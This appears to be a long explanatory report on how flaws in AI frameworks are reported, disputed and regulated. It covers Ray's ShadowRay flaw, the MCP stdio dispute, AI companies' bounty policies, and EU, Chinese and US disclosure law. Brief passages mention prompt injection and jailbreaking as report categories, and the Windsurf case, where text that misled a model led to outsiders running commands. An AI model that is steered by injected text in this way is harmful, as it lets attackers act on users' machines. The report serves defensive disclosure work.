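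Even a wrong report takes time to read. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI-written bug reports, gives an example from Browser-use, a tool that lets AI models operate a web browser. In January 2026, its developers received a report with ten findings from an automated scanner. One finding described an attack that would work only if an outsider could change a certain web address, but the address was fixed in the code. A project member had to check this before rejecting the report. The study also describes a report to the encryption library OpenSSL about a real error that the AI model Claude had found. The maintainer promised a fix and a new test.

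The argument that maintainers owe users nothing is weaker when a company maintains the framework, as Meta, NVIDIA and Modular do, because the company has paid staff and benefits when others use its software. Volunteers can reasonably refuse to write a fix, but announcing that decision would help users a great deal. The maintainers of vLLM left a flaw in their old engine but announced the decision, so users could read the reasons and knew to protect their networks.

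## When do maintainers say that a reported flaw is not a vulnerability?

The vLLM maintainers agreed that their old engine had a flaw but chose not to fix it. Other maintainers reject the report itself, saying that the software works as designed and that anyone who is attacked has misconfigured it. They may then never discuss a fix.

### Ray and the trusted network

The company Anyscale develops Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work over a group of machines called a cluster. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* lists OpenAI, Netflix and Uber among Ray's users. People send work to a cluster through a job-submission interface. In August 2023, researchers at the security firm Bishop Fox found that this interface did not check who was sending a job. A job can contain any code, so anyone who could reach the interface could run commands on the cluster.

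Ray's missing login check became CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) dates the record to 28 November 2023 and shows that MITRE, not Anyscale, assigned the identifier. Anyscale responded two days later in a blog post, *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It called all five flaws that researchers had just published "bugs rather than vulnerabilities", though it had already fixed every one except the missing login check. According to a summary by the content tracker Plushcap, Anyscale regarded the missing check as a design decision and placed Ray's security boundary outside the cluster.

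Anyscale had a reasonable case for saying that Ray's lack of a login was not a vulnerability. Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, so a person with a valid login could still run anything. Operators would need to isolate the cluster even with a login, and Ray's documentation told them to keep it on a strictly controlled network. A login might also have encouraged some operators to put an unsafe cluster on the internet.

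The case against Anyscale is that many operators did not isolate their clusters, and attackers exploited this. In March 2024 Oligo reported that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers, and named the flaw ShadowRay. Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation, according to TechTarget. Both could be true, since victims may not have noticed the attacks or told Anyscale. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* dates the first attacks to September 2023, two months before the flaw was publicly recorded, so publication cannot have started them.

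The attacks continued, and Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* describes campaigns that built a self-spreading network of hijacked clusters. It also reports more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers, meaning servers that attackers could reach, whether or not they broke into them.

Anyscale released a tool that lets operators check whether their clusters are exposed, and it eventually added the authentication it had said in 2023 that it planned to build. According to NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, operators of version 2.52.0 or later can require a secret token. This option first appeared in the public record in December 2025, about two years after Anyscale's original response. A cluster still accepts jobs from anyone who can reach it unless its operator has turned the option on.

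The record is still marked "disputed" and includes Anyscale's explanation. This can mislead people who rely on automated scanners, because a scanner that ignores disputed records will not report the flaw. The description also names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, so a scanner that compares version numbers could miss a newer cluster that has no login. OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) mentions the token but lists no vendor fix or workaround, and it indicates that CISA has not added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used.

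The attacks show that many operators had not followed the documentation, though they don't prove that Anyscale was wrong about Ray's design. Anyscale was in the best position to protect these operators by changing the default.

### How the CVE programme decides

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability (to read data, alter it or disable a service). Its definition, like CERT/CC's, also includes breaches of a security policy.

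The programme's current rules give more specific guidance on default settings, which is where the Ray dispute lies:

- CNAs should normally treat a default as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation or behaves in a way users would not expect.
- They may make an exception if the default is both consistently well documented and widely known.
- They should not normally count a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the default.

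Anyscale could cite its documentation, and Bishop Fox could reply that thousands of exposed clusters are evidence that the risk was not widely known. But these rules did not govern the original decision. MITRE assigned Ray's identifier under version 3.0, which VulDB's *CNA Rules* lists as in force until August 2024, and the programme does not apply changes retroactively.

SGLang is harder to judge under the same guidance because its official serving examples open a connection that Antiproof found closed by default. An operator who copies an example has made a documented change, but the resulting exposure is still a surprise if the guide does not explain the danger.

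If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, the rules say that CNAs should agree, but there is no equivalent rule for when the supplier denies it. If the flaw is private and the responsible CNA finds no vulnerability, the researcher has to use the programme's dispute procedure. If the flaw is public, a higher body decides, as described earlier.

Many frameworks have no CNA of their own. If a supplier will not request an identifier or cannot be reached, MITRE accepts a request from the researcher, provided the claim is unique and valid. A CNA of last resort does not have to notify suppliers outside the programme, so maintainers may learn about an identifier only after it is published. MITRE finds that disputes are more common after publication than before, sometimes because the supplier had no security process or the two sides communicated badly.

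Anyone may dispute a CVE record, and if the CVE Program marks it as disputed, the record must explain why. An earlier version of the program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* states that a patch does not prove that there was a vulnerability. This matters to maintainers who want to make their software safer without admitting that it was faulty, as Anyscale did with its token.

The current rules also allow CNAs to treat an old design as a new vulnerability when attitudes change, and give protocols that send data unencrypted as an example. Internal services without a login could be reclassified in the same way. Even then, the programme can publish a record over the maintainers' objections, but it cannot make them write a fix.

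### Untrusted models

Framework developers take a position on untrusted models that is much like Anyscale's. TensorFlow's security policy treats a model as a program, so running an untrusted model amounts to running untrusted code. PyTorch's policy advises users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer. It also warns that PyTorch's tools for spreading work over several machines are for internal networks only. A researcher obtained an identifier, CVE-2024-48063, for unsafe unpickling in one of those tools, but others disputed it because they considered the behaviour intended.

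Maintainers have much weaker grounds for rejecting a report when a protection they promised has failed. PyTorch's weights-only loader and the "safe mode" in Keras, a library for building models, are both supposed to prevent a model file from running code as it loads. Researchers found ways around both, and the flaws received identifiers and fixes (CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch and CVE-2025-1550 in Keras).

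A scanner provides a weaker guarantee than a loader because people expect it to miss some malicious files. Under the CVE Program's rules, bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection method is not normally a vulnerability, but it can be one if the method is fundamentally ineffective or the attacker exploits a specific mistake in the code. PickleScan's failure to detect a malicious model might therefore not get a CVE identifier, whereas CERT/CC did record the gap in SGLang's SafeUnpickler as a vulnerability.

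### The Model Context Protocol

A larger dispute began in 2026 over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created in late 2024. In one common arrangement, called stdio, a host program such as a code editor starts an MCP server on the same computer. The host reads the server's startup command from a configuration, so an attacker who can change the configuration can choose what the computer runs.

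The security company OX Security contacted Anthropic about this in January 2026 and published its findings in April. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes the behaviour as a vulnerability at the core of MCP. The researchers ran commands on six live platforms. They estimated that up to 200,000 servers were vulnerable and found about 7,400 of them on the public internet.

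According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report*, which quotes several of the responses, Anthropic replied that the design "does represent a secure default". LangChain's developers answered that people who write applications must check input from untrusted sources. Cursor's developers pointed out that users of their code editor must approve configuration changes.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* names 13 products whose developers rejected the report, including tools from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google. They gave three kinds of reason:

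- The product is meant to let its users run code.
- The code only connects programs, and developers who build on it are responsible for using it safely.
- The command runs in a sandbox, so an attacker cannot reach other people's data.

OX accepted that a sandbox protects other users' data but pointed out that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or to hide the source of other attacks.

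In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, Abderrahmane Smimite, whose team maintains its own MCP server, defends Anthropic's position on technical grounds. Smimite observes that the products OX lists are all host programs and that the official Python software development kit (SDK) for MCP is not among them. The SDK relies on the host to supply a safe command. On this view, the mistake belongs to hosts that let outsiders influence the command, though Smimite still considers it a realistic and serious problem.

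The best evidence for OX's position comes from Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Its developers had restricted which commands users could run, as Anthropic expects, but OX got around the restriction. flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a rival approach to MCP security, concludes that checks in individual applications cannot make up for the design. But the Flowise bypass also weakens one of OX's proposals, that Anthropic add a list of permitted commands to the SDKs, because attackers might get around that list too.

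Another of OX's proposals looks more useful. Anthropic could require developers to switch on a clearly named "dangerous mode" before their programs accept commands that users can change. This would not stop an attack by itself, but developers would have to accept the risk knowingly. Anthropic declined this and OX's other proposals but added a warning to its security guidance.

Under the CVE rules, each product that uses a feature unsafely gets its own identifier, as with pickle. If there is no safe way to use the feature, the feature itself gets a single identifier instead. OX advises developers to let users choose only from trusted commands prepared in advance, which implies that safe use is possible. Separate identifiers therefore seem right, and the affected products did receive them. When OX published, the developers of three of the ten products on its list had released patches. A fix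 in the SDKs might have protected all ten sooner, even if the rules did not require Anthropic to make one.

It also mattered whether the user had to approve the change. OX found similar behaviour in several coding assistants, but only Windsurf received a vulnerability identifier, because an attack on it needed no click from the user, while the others asked for approval first. OX objected that users might approve a change without knowing what it contained.

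According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the SDKs do not protect two programs from each other when they communicate through stdio. The maintainers are therefore likely to reject a report that assumes such protection. They do accept reports about login bypasses, leaked tokens and sandbox escapes. If a flaw in one SDK may affect the others, they check those too so that the fixes can be released together.

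### What AI companies accept

Policies that say which flaws are not vulnerabilities are uncommon. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied how 264 AI companies handle vulnerability reports. The researchers took the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner, then searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and the web for reporting instructions. They found none for 96 companies (36%). Another 40% offered rewards for reports, and the rest had either an unpaid programme or just a contact address.

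Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The team divided these companies' statements about AI into 422 passages and labelled each by topic. Two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement). One of them then labelled the rest.

The table shows how often the policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of report. The numbers are small because few policies went into this much detail.

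| Kind of report | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions in the model's input) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 |

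Companies most readily accepted reports that described a familiar security failure. Eight companies excluded some AI reports because they lacked a demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because researchers could not reproduce the problem reliably. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate faults that it can fix directly.

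Piao and colleagues call 46 companies "proactive", 115 "silent" and 103 "restrictive". The label "restrictive" is a little misleading, since 96 of the 103 had no reporting channel and only seven refused AI reports outright. Silence does not necessarily mean refusal either, since Cursor's developers had fixed some AI vulnerabilities even though its policy did not mention them.

The study covers the policies of companies, not open-source projects, up to August 2025. Among its categories, data science and machine-learning platforms are probably the closest to AI frameworks. They were the least likely to accept reports, and 68% offered no channel for them.

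### Flaw or vulnerability?

Some researchers think the word "vulnerability" is too narrow because it leaves out many of the ways AI can fail. A model might give dangerous medical advice or treat one group unfairly without any attacker. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents involving the companies they studied, but that only 5% of those companies accepted reports about such problems.

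In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee proposed a separate process for "flaws", a category that would include these failures. Developers would describe what a model is meant to do, and researchers could report cases where it falls short. An independent panel would settle their disagreements.

CERT/CC researchers had explored a less drastic change in 2021, in a thought experiment about giving CVE identifiers to weaknesses in machine-learning algorithms and models. They thought the identifiers could help academic researchers, who already knew about many such weaknesses, communicate with the people who run the systems. But for some weaknesses, it would be hard to write a useful record. If the same trick can fool nearly every model trained in a certain way, the record has no single vendor to name and perhaps no safe version to recommend.

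The opposing view is that existing processes handle security failures in AI systems well enough. If a company's data leaks, the victims care little whether the attacker exploited a faulty database or a language model. The Windsurf case supports this view. The attack began with text that misled a model, but it ended with an outsider running commands on someone's computer, and the flaw received an ordinary CVE identifier.

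For AI frameworks, the case against a wider definition of vulnerability is more convincing. The flaws in SGLang and Llama Stack easily fit the existing definition, and CNAs are not allowed to refuse an identifier just because a product uses AI. A wider definition would mainly help people who want to report a model's behaviour. It could also bring framework maintainers reports of problems they cannot fix in their code.

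A wider category would not have settled the disputes over Ray and MCP either. Both sides agreed that an attacker's code would run, but disagreed about who was responsible for keeping the attacker out. A "disputed" mark leaves operators to judge for themselves whether the default is safe. The independent panel that Cattell and colleagues proposed might have been more useful, because it could have examined how people deployed the software and recommended a safer default.

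## Does any law oblige someone to fix the flaw?

The CVE Program can record a flaw over the maintainers' objections, but only a law or a contract can compel anyone to repair it. The European Union and China both require software suppliers to repair flaws, although the EU's requirement does not start until December 2027. The United States has no such general requirement. None of the three clearly obliges a volunteer to write a patch.

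### What manufacturers owe in the European Union

*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Their other main duties, including fixing flaws, start on 11 December 2027. The EU's legal database marks the act as changed, but probably only by a correction, since the latest consolidated text listed there dates from the day of publication.

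A software company counts as a manufacturer if it charges for its product. It can also become one by using free software to make money from other products, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission approved in July. Offering separate paid support is not enough by itself. The guidance is not binding, and *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an unofficial overview from cyberresilienceact.eu, lists formal adoption as still to come.

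From December 2027, a manufacturer must:

- deal effectively with vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use the product, which normally means at least five years;
- have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact point where users can report flaws;
- check the components it builds in, including free ones, for example by looking at their update history and at public vulnerability databases;
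- tell the maintainers if it finds a flaw in a component, fix the flaw in its own product, and give the maintainers any fix it has written.

The last duty matters most for AI frameworks, because many companies sell products that contain a framework they did not write. A manufacturer that neglects these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The article that sets out the duties does not specify how many days a manufacturer has to fix a flaw.

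These duties don't apply to products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them, and an ordinary security update doesn't normally count as a substantial modification. According to Orrick, later downloads of the same version don't count as new products. A company could therefore keep supplying an old release for some time without a duty under the act to fix it, though the reporting duty covers old releases too.

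The act also leaves out most software that customers only use remotely. A company that runs vLLM on its own servers and sells access to a model through a website usually provides a service rather than a product. A separate EU directive sets security rules for medium-sized and large cloud providers.

### Foundations and volunteers under the EU act

The act sets lighter rules for "open-source software stewards". A steward is an organisation that gives lasting support to free software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping that software viable. OSADL, an industry association, considers the Apache Software Foundation very probably a steward in *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* *OSS and the CRA* (2025), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), suggests that OpenSSF might be one for Sigstore, a project for signing software. By the same reasoning,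 the PyTorch Foundation, which hosts PyTorch and vLLM, is a likely steward.

A steward must write a policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and it must cooperate with the authorities. It must report an exploited flaw if it takes part in developing the software. But it does not have to write a fix, and the European Commission confirms that stewards face no fines. A steward must warn users only when a severe incident affects systems it provides for development, such as a server that builds new releases, not whenever attackers exploit a flaw in the code.

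Some companies give away one version of their software and sell another that is almost identical. Under the Commission's guidance, such a company has a manufacturer's duties for the paid version but only a steward's duties for the free one. An individual who does the same has no duties for the free version.

The act's rules for manufacturers do not apply to free software that nobody monetises. Donations or code from companies do not by themselves make a project commercial, so companies that use SGLang could pay for security work without turning its maintainers into manufacturers. People who contribute code but do not control releases have no responsibility under the act, and a site does not become a distributor just by hosting the code.

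As a result, many frameworks will have nobody upstream with a legal duty. heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the ORC Working Group, which has written a white paper for stewards, believes most open-source projects have no steward. BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* questions how well stewards' policies will work when developers don't have to patch anything, although it expects most open-source communities to act quickly.

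### The EU's reporting deadlines

A manufacturer's reporting duty begins when it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. It then has three deadlines:

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Fuller notification, with any steps users can take | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report on the flaw, its impact and the fix | 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available |

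The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The 14-day period starts only once a fix or workaround exists, so it does not set a deadline for writing the fix. A researcher's discovery does not trigger the reporting duty. Orca knew of no attacks on SGLang when it published in March 2026, so a company selling SGLang would have had nothing to report then, even if the rule had already applied.

Manufacturers submit their reports through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to a national incident-response team, which forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform opened on 11 September, the day the duty began. It launched in English only, and companies have to fill in a web form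 because their systems cannot submit reports automatically. A manufacturer that picks the wrong national team may have to resubmit the report.

ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) lists stewards alongside manufacturers, but Markovic points out that stewards have until 11 December 2027. The act gives the same date, because its article on stewards did not come into effect early, as some other parts did. There is little evidence yet on whether the platform helps. ENISA's first report on trends in the notifications and the Commission's review of the platform are both due by September 2028.

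### China's rules on product vulnerabilities

China's rules have been in force since 1 September 2021 (Digital Policy Alert, *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*). They apply to "network product providers", who must make sure flaws in their products are patched promptly and help users protect themselves (Mok 2021, *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). Providers must also maintain a channel for reports and keep records of the reports they receive for at least six months (HackerOne, *Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*).

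Vendors must also report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. This duty is much wider than the EU's because it covers flaws that nobody has exploited. Two days is rarely enough time to write and release a fix, so the ministry will often learn of a flaw while users are still exposed.

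Accounts differ on whether researchers must also report to the government. Lawfare says the 48-hour rule applies to researchers, and Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) applies it to anyone in China who finds a flaw. The Record's account is more convincing because it ties the deadline to a specific article of the rules about vendors, and HackerOne's summary indicates that the rules only "encourage" other organisations and individuals to report.

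The ministry may expect more in practice. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, which did not maintain Log4j, reported a critical flaw in that widely used logging library to its host, the Apache Software Foundation. Reuters reported the next month that the ministry had suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly about the flaw.

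The rules also bar researchers from publishing a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, according to B2B Cyber Security. Vumetric adds that researchers may not give information about the flaw to anyone overseas except the product's manufacturer.

The effect is clearest for frameworks that Chinese companies maintain, such as ms-swift, from Alibaba's ModelScope team. A researcher anywhere who reports a flaw to such a company should assume that the ministry will know within two days. It is less clear whether a university group or a volunteer in China counts as a "provider", or what happens when an international project has only a few maintainers there. A Chinese company that sells a product containing the framework could have a duty to report even if the project does not.

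Researchers in China may still report a flaw to the maintainers of a foreign framework, assuming the maintainers count as its manufacturer. They have fewer options if the maintainers do not answer. CERT/CC is an overseas organisation, so the researchers apparently could not ask it for help, as Stepansky did with SGLang. They also could not publish an unpatched flaw after 45 days, as CERT/CC does, without first coordinating with the ministry and the unresponsive maintainers.

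### The United States

No general US law requires a supplier to accept vulnerability reports or fix its software, but some industries have their own rules. Makers of internet-connected medical devices, for example, must give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for handling vulnerabilities, including through coordinated disclosure.

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that fail to protect consumers' data. In January 2022, when attackers were exploiting the Log4j flaw, the commission warned companies using Log4j that it would pursue those that did not take reasonable steps against this and similar known flaws. The warning did not address the volunteers who maintained Log4j. A company that exposes customers' data by leaving an AI framework unpatched could face similar action.

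Federal agencies have firmer duties than their suppliers. In 2020 CISA ordered civilian agencies to publish disclosure policies for their own systems. A year later it ordered them to deal with every flaw on its public list of known exploited vulnerabilities by a set date. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) discusses how this US category relates to the EU's "actively exploited" flaws. One practical difference is that the EU requires the manufacturer to report such flaws to the authorities, while CISA's order requires government customers to protect themselves.

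CISA's list also leaves gaps. CISA normally adds a flaw only if users can take a clear step against it, which makes it harder to list a flaw that maintainers have ignored. The missing login check in Ray was apparently not on the list despite years of attacks, so this order would not have given agencies a deadline to deal with it.

Federal purchasing policy also put some pressure on suppliers for a few years. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to obtain statements about secure development from their software suppliers. A supplier that signed the standard form confirmed that it ran a disclosure programme and dealt with reported flaws in good time. In January 2026 the office withdrew this government-wide requirement and let agencies decide what to ask for. Even the earlier policy exempted free open-source software that an agency downloaded directly. Individual contracts can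 still require a supplier to fix flaws, but a researcher usually cannot see or enforce them.

### One flaw in three settings

Suppose a researcher finds that an AI framework unpickles messages from anyone on the network, as SGLang did. The table shows who would have to act if volunteers, a foundation or a company were responsible for the affected version. It assumes that the full EU act applies and that the company first sold its version after December 2027.

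| Who controls the version | European Union | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers who give it away | No duty | Unclear whether they are "providers"; if so, report within two days and fix promptly | No general duty |
| A foundation acting as steward | Have a policy for handling flaws; report attacks if it helps develop the software | The same uncertainty as for volunteers | No general duty |
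| A company that sells a packaged version | Fix its version, tell the maintainers and share any fix; report attacks within 24 hours and warn users | Report to the ministry within two days and fix promptly | Only what a contract or an industry's rules require |

In the EU, the company must fix its product even if the framework's volunteers never reply. It must also offer them its patch, but they can leave it unused, as SGLang's maintainers did with CERT/CC's patch. The company's customers would then be safe, but people who had downloaded the free version would still be exposed. If attackers began using the flaw, the company would have to send its first warning within a day, but the volunteers would still not have to do anything.

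A business that downloads the free version and runs it only for itself is in the weakest position. Because nobody sold it the software, the EU act doesn't require anyone to give it a fix.

### Should the law require a fix?

The best argument for these duties is that companies profit from frameworks and can pay for repairs, while their customers often cannot inspect the code. The EU act's preamble lists insufficient and inconsistent security updates among the problems that led to the law. The act's rules largely match Thomas Depierre's distinction between a paid supplier and someone who gives code away. The act also mentions a separate EU directive on product liability, under which a manufacturer may have to compensate people for damage caused by missing security updates, even if it was not at fault.

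The act may still burden open-source developers. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* warns that the requirements may be unfamiliar to many people who work only on open-source projects. Volunteers have no legal duty to respond, but the companies that use their code will have to examine it and report what they find. If ten companies sell products containing the same framework, its maintainers could receive ten reports of one flaw. Whether the act helps or hurts them will depend largely on how many of those reports include a usable patch.

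Critics also worry that governments will learn of flaws before users can protect themselves. In the EU, several national teams and ENISA may receive details of an unpatched flaw, and a leak could expose it to more attackers. The act limits this risk by requiring strict security and need-to-know sharing when no fix exists. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting says a national team can delay passing on a notification in exceptional circumstances, and the act gives an ongoing coordinated disclosure as one possible reason. The duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, so some attackers know about a flaw before the authorities do.

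The objection is much more serious in China's case, because the ministry receives reports of flaws that attackers may not know about. An Atlantic Council report, as described by B2B Cyber Security, warns that the Chinese state controls hacking groups and could immediately use the information in attacks. The think tank's experts even suspect that the ministry's database explains a steady supply of zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before a fix exists. This is hard to prove, because an attack seldom reveals how the attacker learned of the flaw. But a researcher who reports to a Chinese company cannot control who reads the report once it reaches the ministry.

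## Where can a researcher send a report?

Where a researcher sends a report largely determines who reads it and what happens if nobody answers. Most researchers start with the project or, if a company maintains the framework, with the company's reporting programme. They can also report to a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) with no connection to the project, such as the security company VulnCheck or the vulnerability database VulDB, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC or CISA.

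| Channel | Who reads the report first | Who can assign a CVE identifier | Who else usually hears before publication | If the maintainers do not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub private report | The maintainers | GitHub, if the maintainers ask | People the maintainers invite | Nothing further happens |
| Email address in a security policy | Whoever checks the inbox | A CNA that the maintainers or researcher ask | Nobody, unless the maintainers pass it on | Nothing further happens |
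| Company programme | Company staff or a contractor | The company, if it is a CNA | Few people outside the company | The researcher has to try another channel |
| Independent CNA | The CNA's staff | The CNA, if no other is better placed | Varies | The CNA can still publish a record |
| CERT/CC | Its analysts | CERT/CC | Other affected vendors | CERT/CC can publish, by default after 45 days |
| CISA | Its disclosure team | CISA | Other affected suppliers | CISA can publish an advisory |

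### Reporting to the project

GitHub's private reporting is often the simplest option, but maintainers have to turn it on. The researcher fills in a form on the project's page, which creates a draft advisory that only the researcher and the maintainers can see. They can discuss the flaw there and work on a fix in a private copy of the code. GitHub is a CNA, so the maintainers, but not the researcher, can ask it for a CVE identifier.

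Because these reports are private, a second researcher who finds the same flaw can't see the first report. If the maintainers ignore a report, nobody at GitHub takes over. Both problems occurred with SGLang.

If private reporting is off, the researcher can look for an address in the project's security policy. If there is no policy, publicly asking for a private contact without describing the flaw is safer than filing an ordinary bug report.

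A project without security staff could also name an outside coordinator in its policy, though someone on the project would still have to answer the coordinator. According to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026), the guidance allows a coordinator such as CISA to replace or supplement a supplier's own programme.

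### Company programmes and Huntr

When a company maintains the framework, as NVIDIA does with TensorRT-LLM, the company's programme is the natural first choice because its staff can write the fix. Some companies receive reports through a contractor. Anthropic has a form on HackerOne, and OpenAI has one on Bugcrowd, whose staff also sort the reports.

These programmes normally cover only the company's own systems. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). But a researcher who found a flaw in a volunteer project that OpenAI used would probably have to report it to the volunteers, who may have no money for rewards.

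Huntr used to fill part of this gap by paying for reports of flaws in open-source AI software. Adam Nygate founded it in 2020, and the security company Protect AI bought it in 2023 and limited it to AI. Huntr was also a CNA, so it could assign identifiers, and Protect AI described it at the time as the world's fifth largest. Palo Alto Networks' *Get to know Adam Nygate* names Hugging Face, LlamaIndex and LangChain among Huntr's open-source partners.

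Palo Alto Networks acquired Huntr in July 2025. Huntr has since announced that it is ending open-source bounties and will focus "exclusively" on competitions in which people attack AI systems. A researcher who finds a flaw in vLLM on their own initiative should therefore not expect Huntr to pay for it or pass it on. Security policies written before the change may still direct people to Huntr.

### Independent CNAs

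VulnCheck and VulDB can assign identifiers for flaws in other people's software if no other CNA has a better claim. This helps a researcher whose report has gone unanswered, because users can still learn about the flaw.

VulnCheck did this for AITER, an AMD library that speeds up AI models on the company's chips. NVD received VulnCheck's record on 1 June 2026. AITER unpickled ZeroMQ messages without checking who sent them, the same mistake Oligo had found in six other projects. The faulty file has the same name as one in vLLM, so this may be another case of copied code.

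Other organisations then added to the record. CISA linked it to a public issue on AITER's GitHub page the next day, and by mid-July Red Hat had listed three of its own products as affected. Red Hat's customers could now find out whether they were running AITER, which some of them had probably never heard of.

The AITER record covers every version up to 0.1.14 but does not list a safe version. An independent CNA cannot change the code and may not know anyone who can, so a researcher who reports to one first risks making a flaw public before anyone has started to fix it.

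### National coordinators

Coordinators choose which cases to take. CERT/CC considers whether the vendor is unresponsive, whether the researcher wants to remain anonymous, and whether a vendor has fixed a critical flaw without clearly telling users. It typically treats a vendor as unresponsive after about two weeks of silence.

Researchers can send a report to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) through its *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, and can use a pseudonym. CERT/CC shares researchers' contact details with vendors unless they object. A researcher can submit the form without an account but needs one to follow the case.

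CERT/CC and CISA used to share a reporting platform called VINCE. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reported that CISA opened its own version, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026. CERT/CC still accepts reports through VINCE, but since 17 November anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use VINCE-NT. People with open cases should not need to start again. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a coordinator would contact them with a date for the move.

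According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, which predates the move, researchers could also stay anonymous on the shared platform by opening an account with an email address and username that did not identify them, though this limited how far they could take part in discussions.

Other countries have their own coordinators. Japan's is JPCERT/CC, which helped write CISA's July 2026 guide, as did the Dutch and British national cyber security centres. EU law requires each member state to name a team that can act as an intermediary between researchers and suppliers.

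Any of these bodies may take time to read a report. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA's team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August 2026, noticeably more than it had a year earlier.

### Industry clearinghouses

AI tools now find flaws faster than many maintainers can read the reports, so companies have begun to pool them. The Linux Foundation and OpenSSF launched one such effort, Akrites, in June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, NVIDIA and GitHub are among the companies behind its open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*.

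Within two months, Akrites had received thousands of reports, and its technology chief estimated that 30% were duplicates (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). Its developers are building a platform on VINCE that will use language models to spot duplicates and draft patches. They expected to open it in September, but it is unclear whether they did, or whether individual researchers will be able to use it.

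Athena, a coalition led by the security company Chainguard, also plans to merge duplicates and send maintainers reports in batches. It had already processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The US government has its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises for it overblown but thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

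### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI is an open-source website that lets a researcher fill in one form and send it to several organisations. To design it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting problems with AI. They recorded what each system accepted, which questions it included and what happened to a report afterwards.

The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts saw early versions of the form, and security researchers tested it by reporting flaws they had already found. Some of the organisations maintain frameworks, such as Meta, NVIDIA and Hugging Face, but none was an independent framework project.

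Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many AI researchers did not know which channels existed, and they were less familiar with CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE than software security experts were.

The forms also varied a great deal in length. The ranges in the table arise because some questions appear only after certain answers.

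| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Intended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Software vulnerabilities |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | Security incidents |
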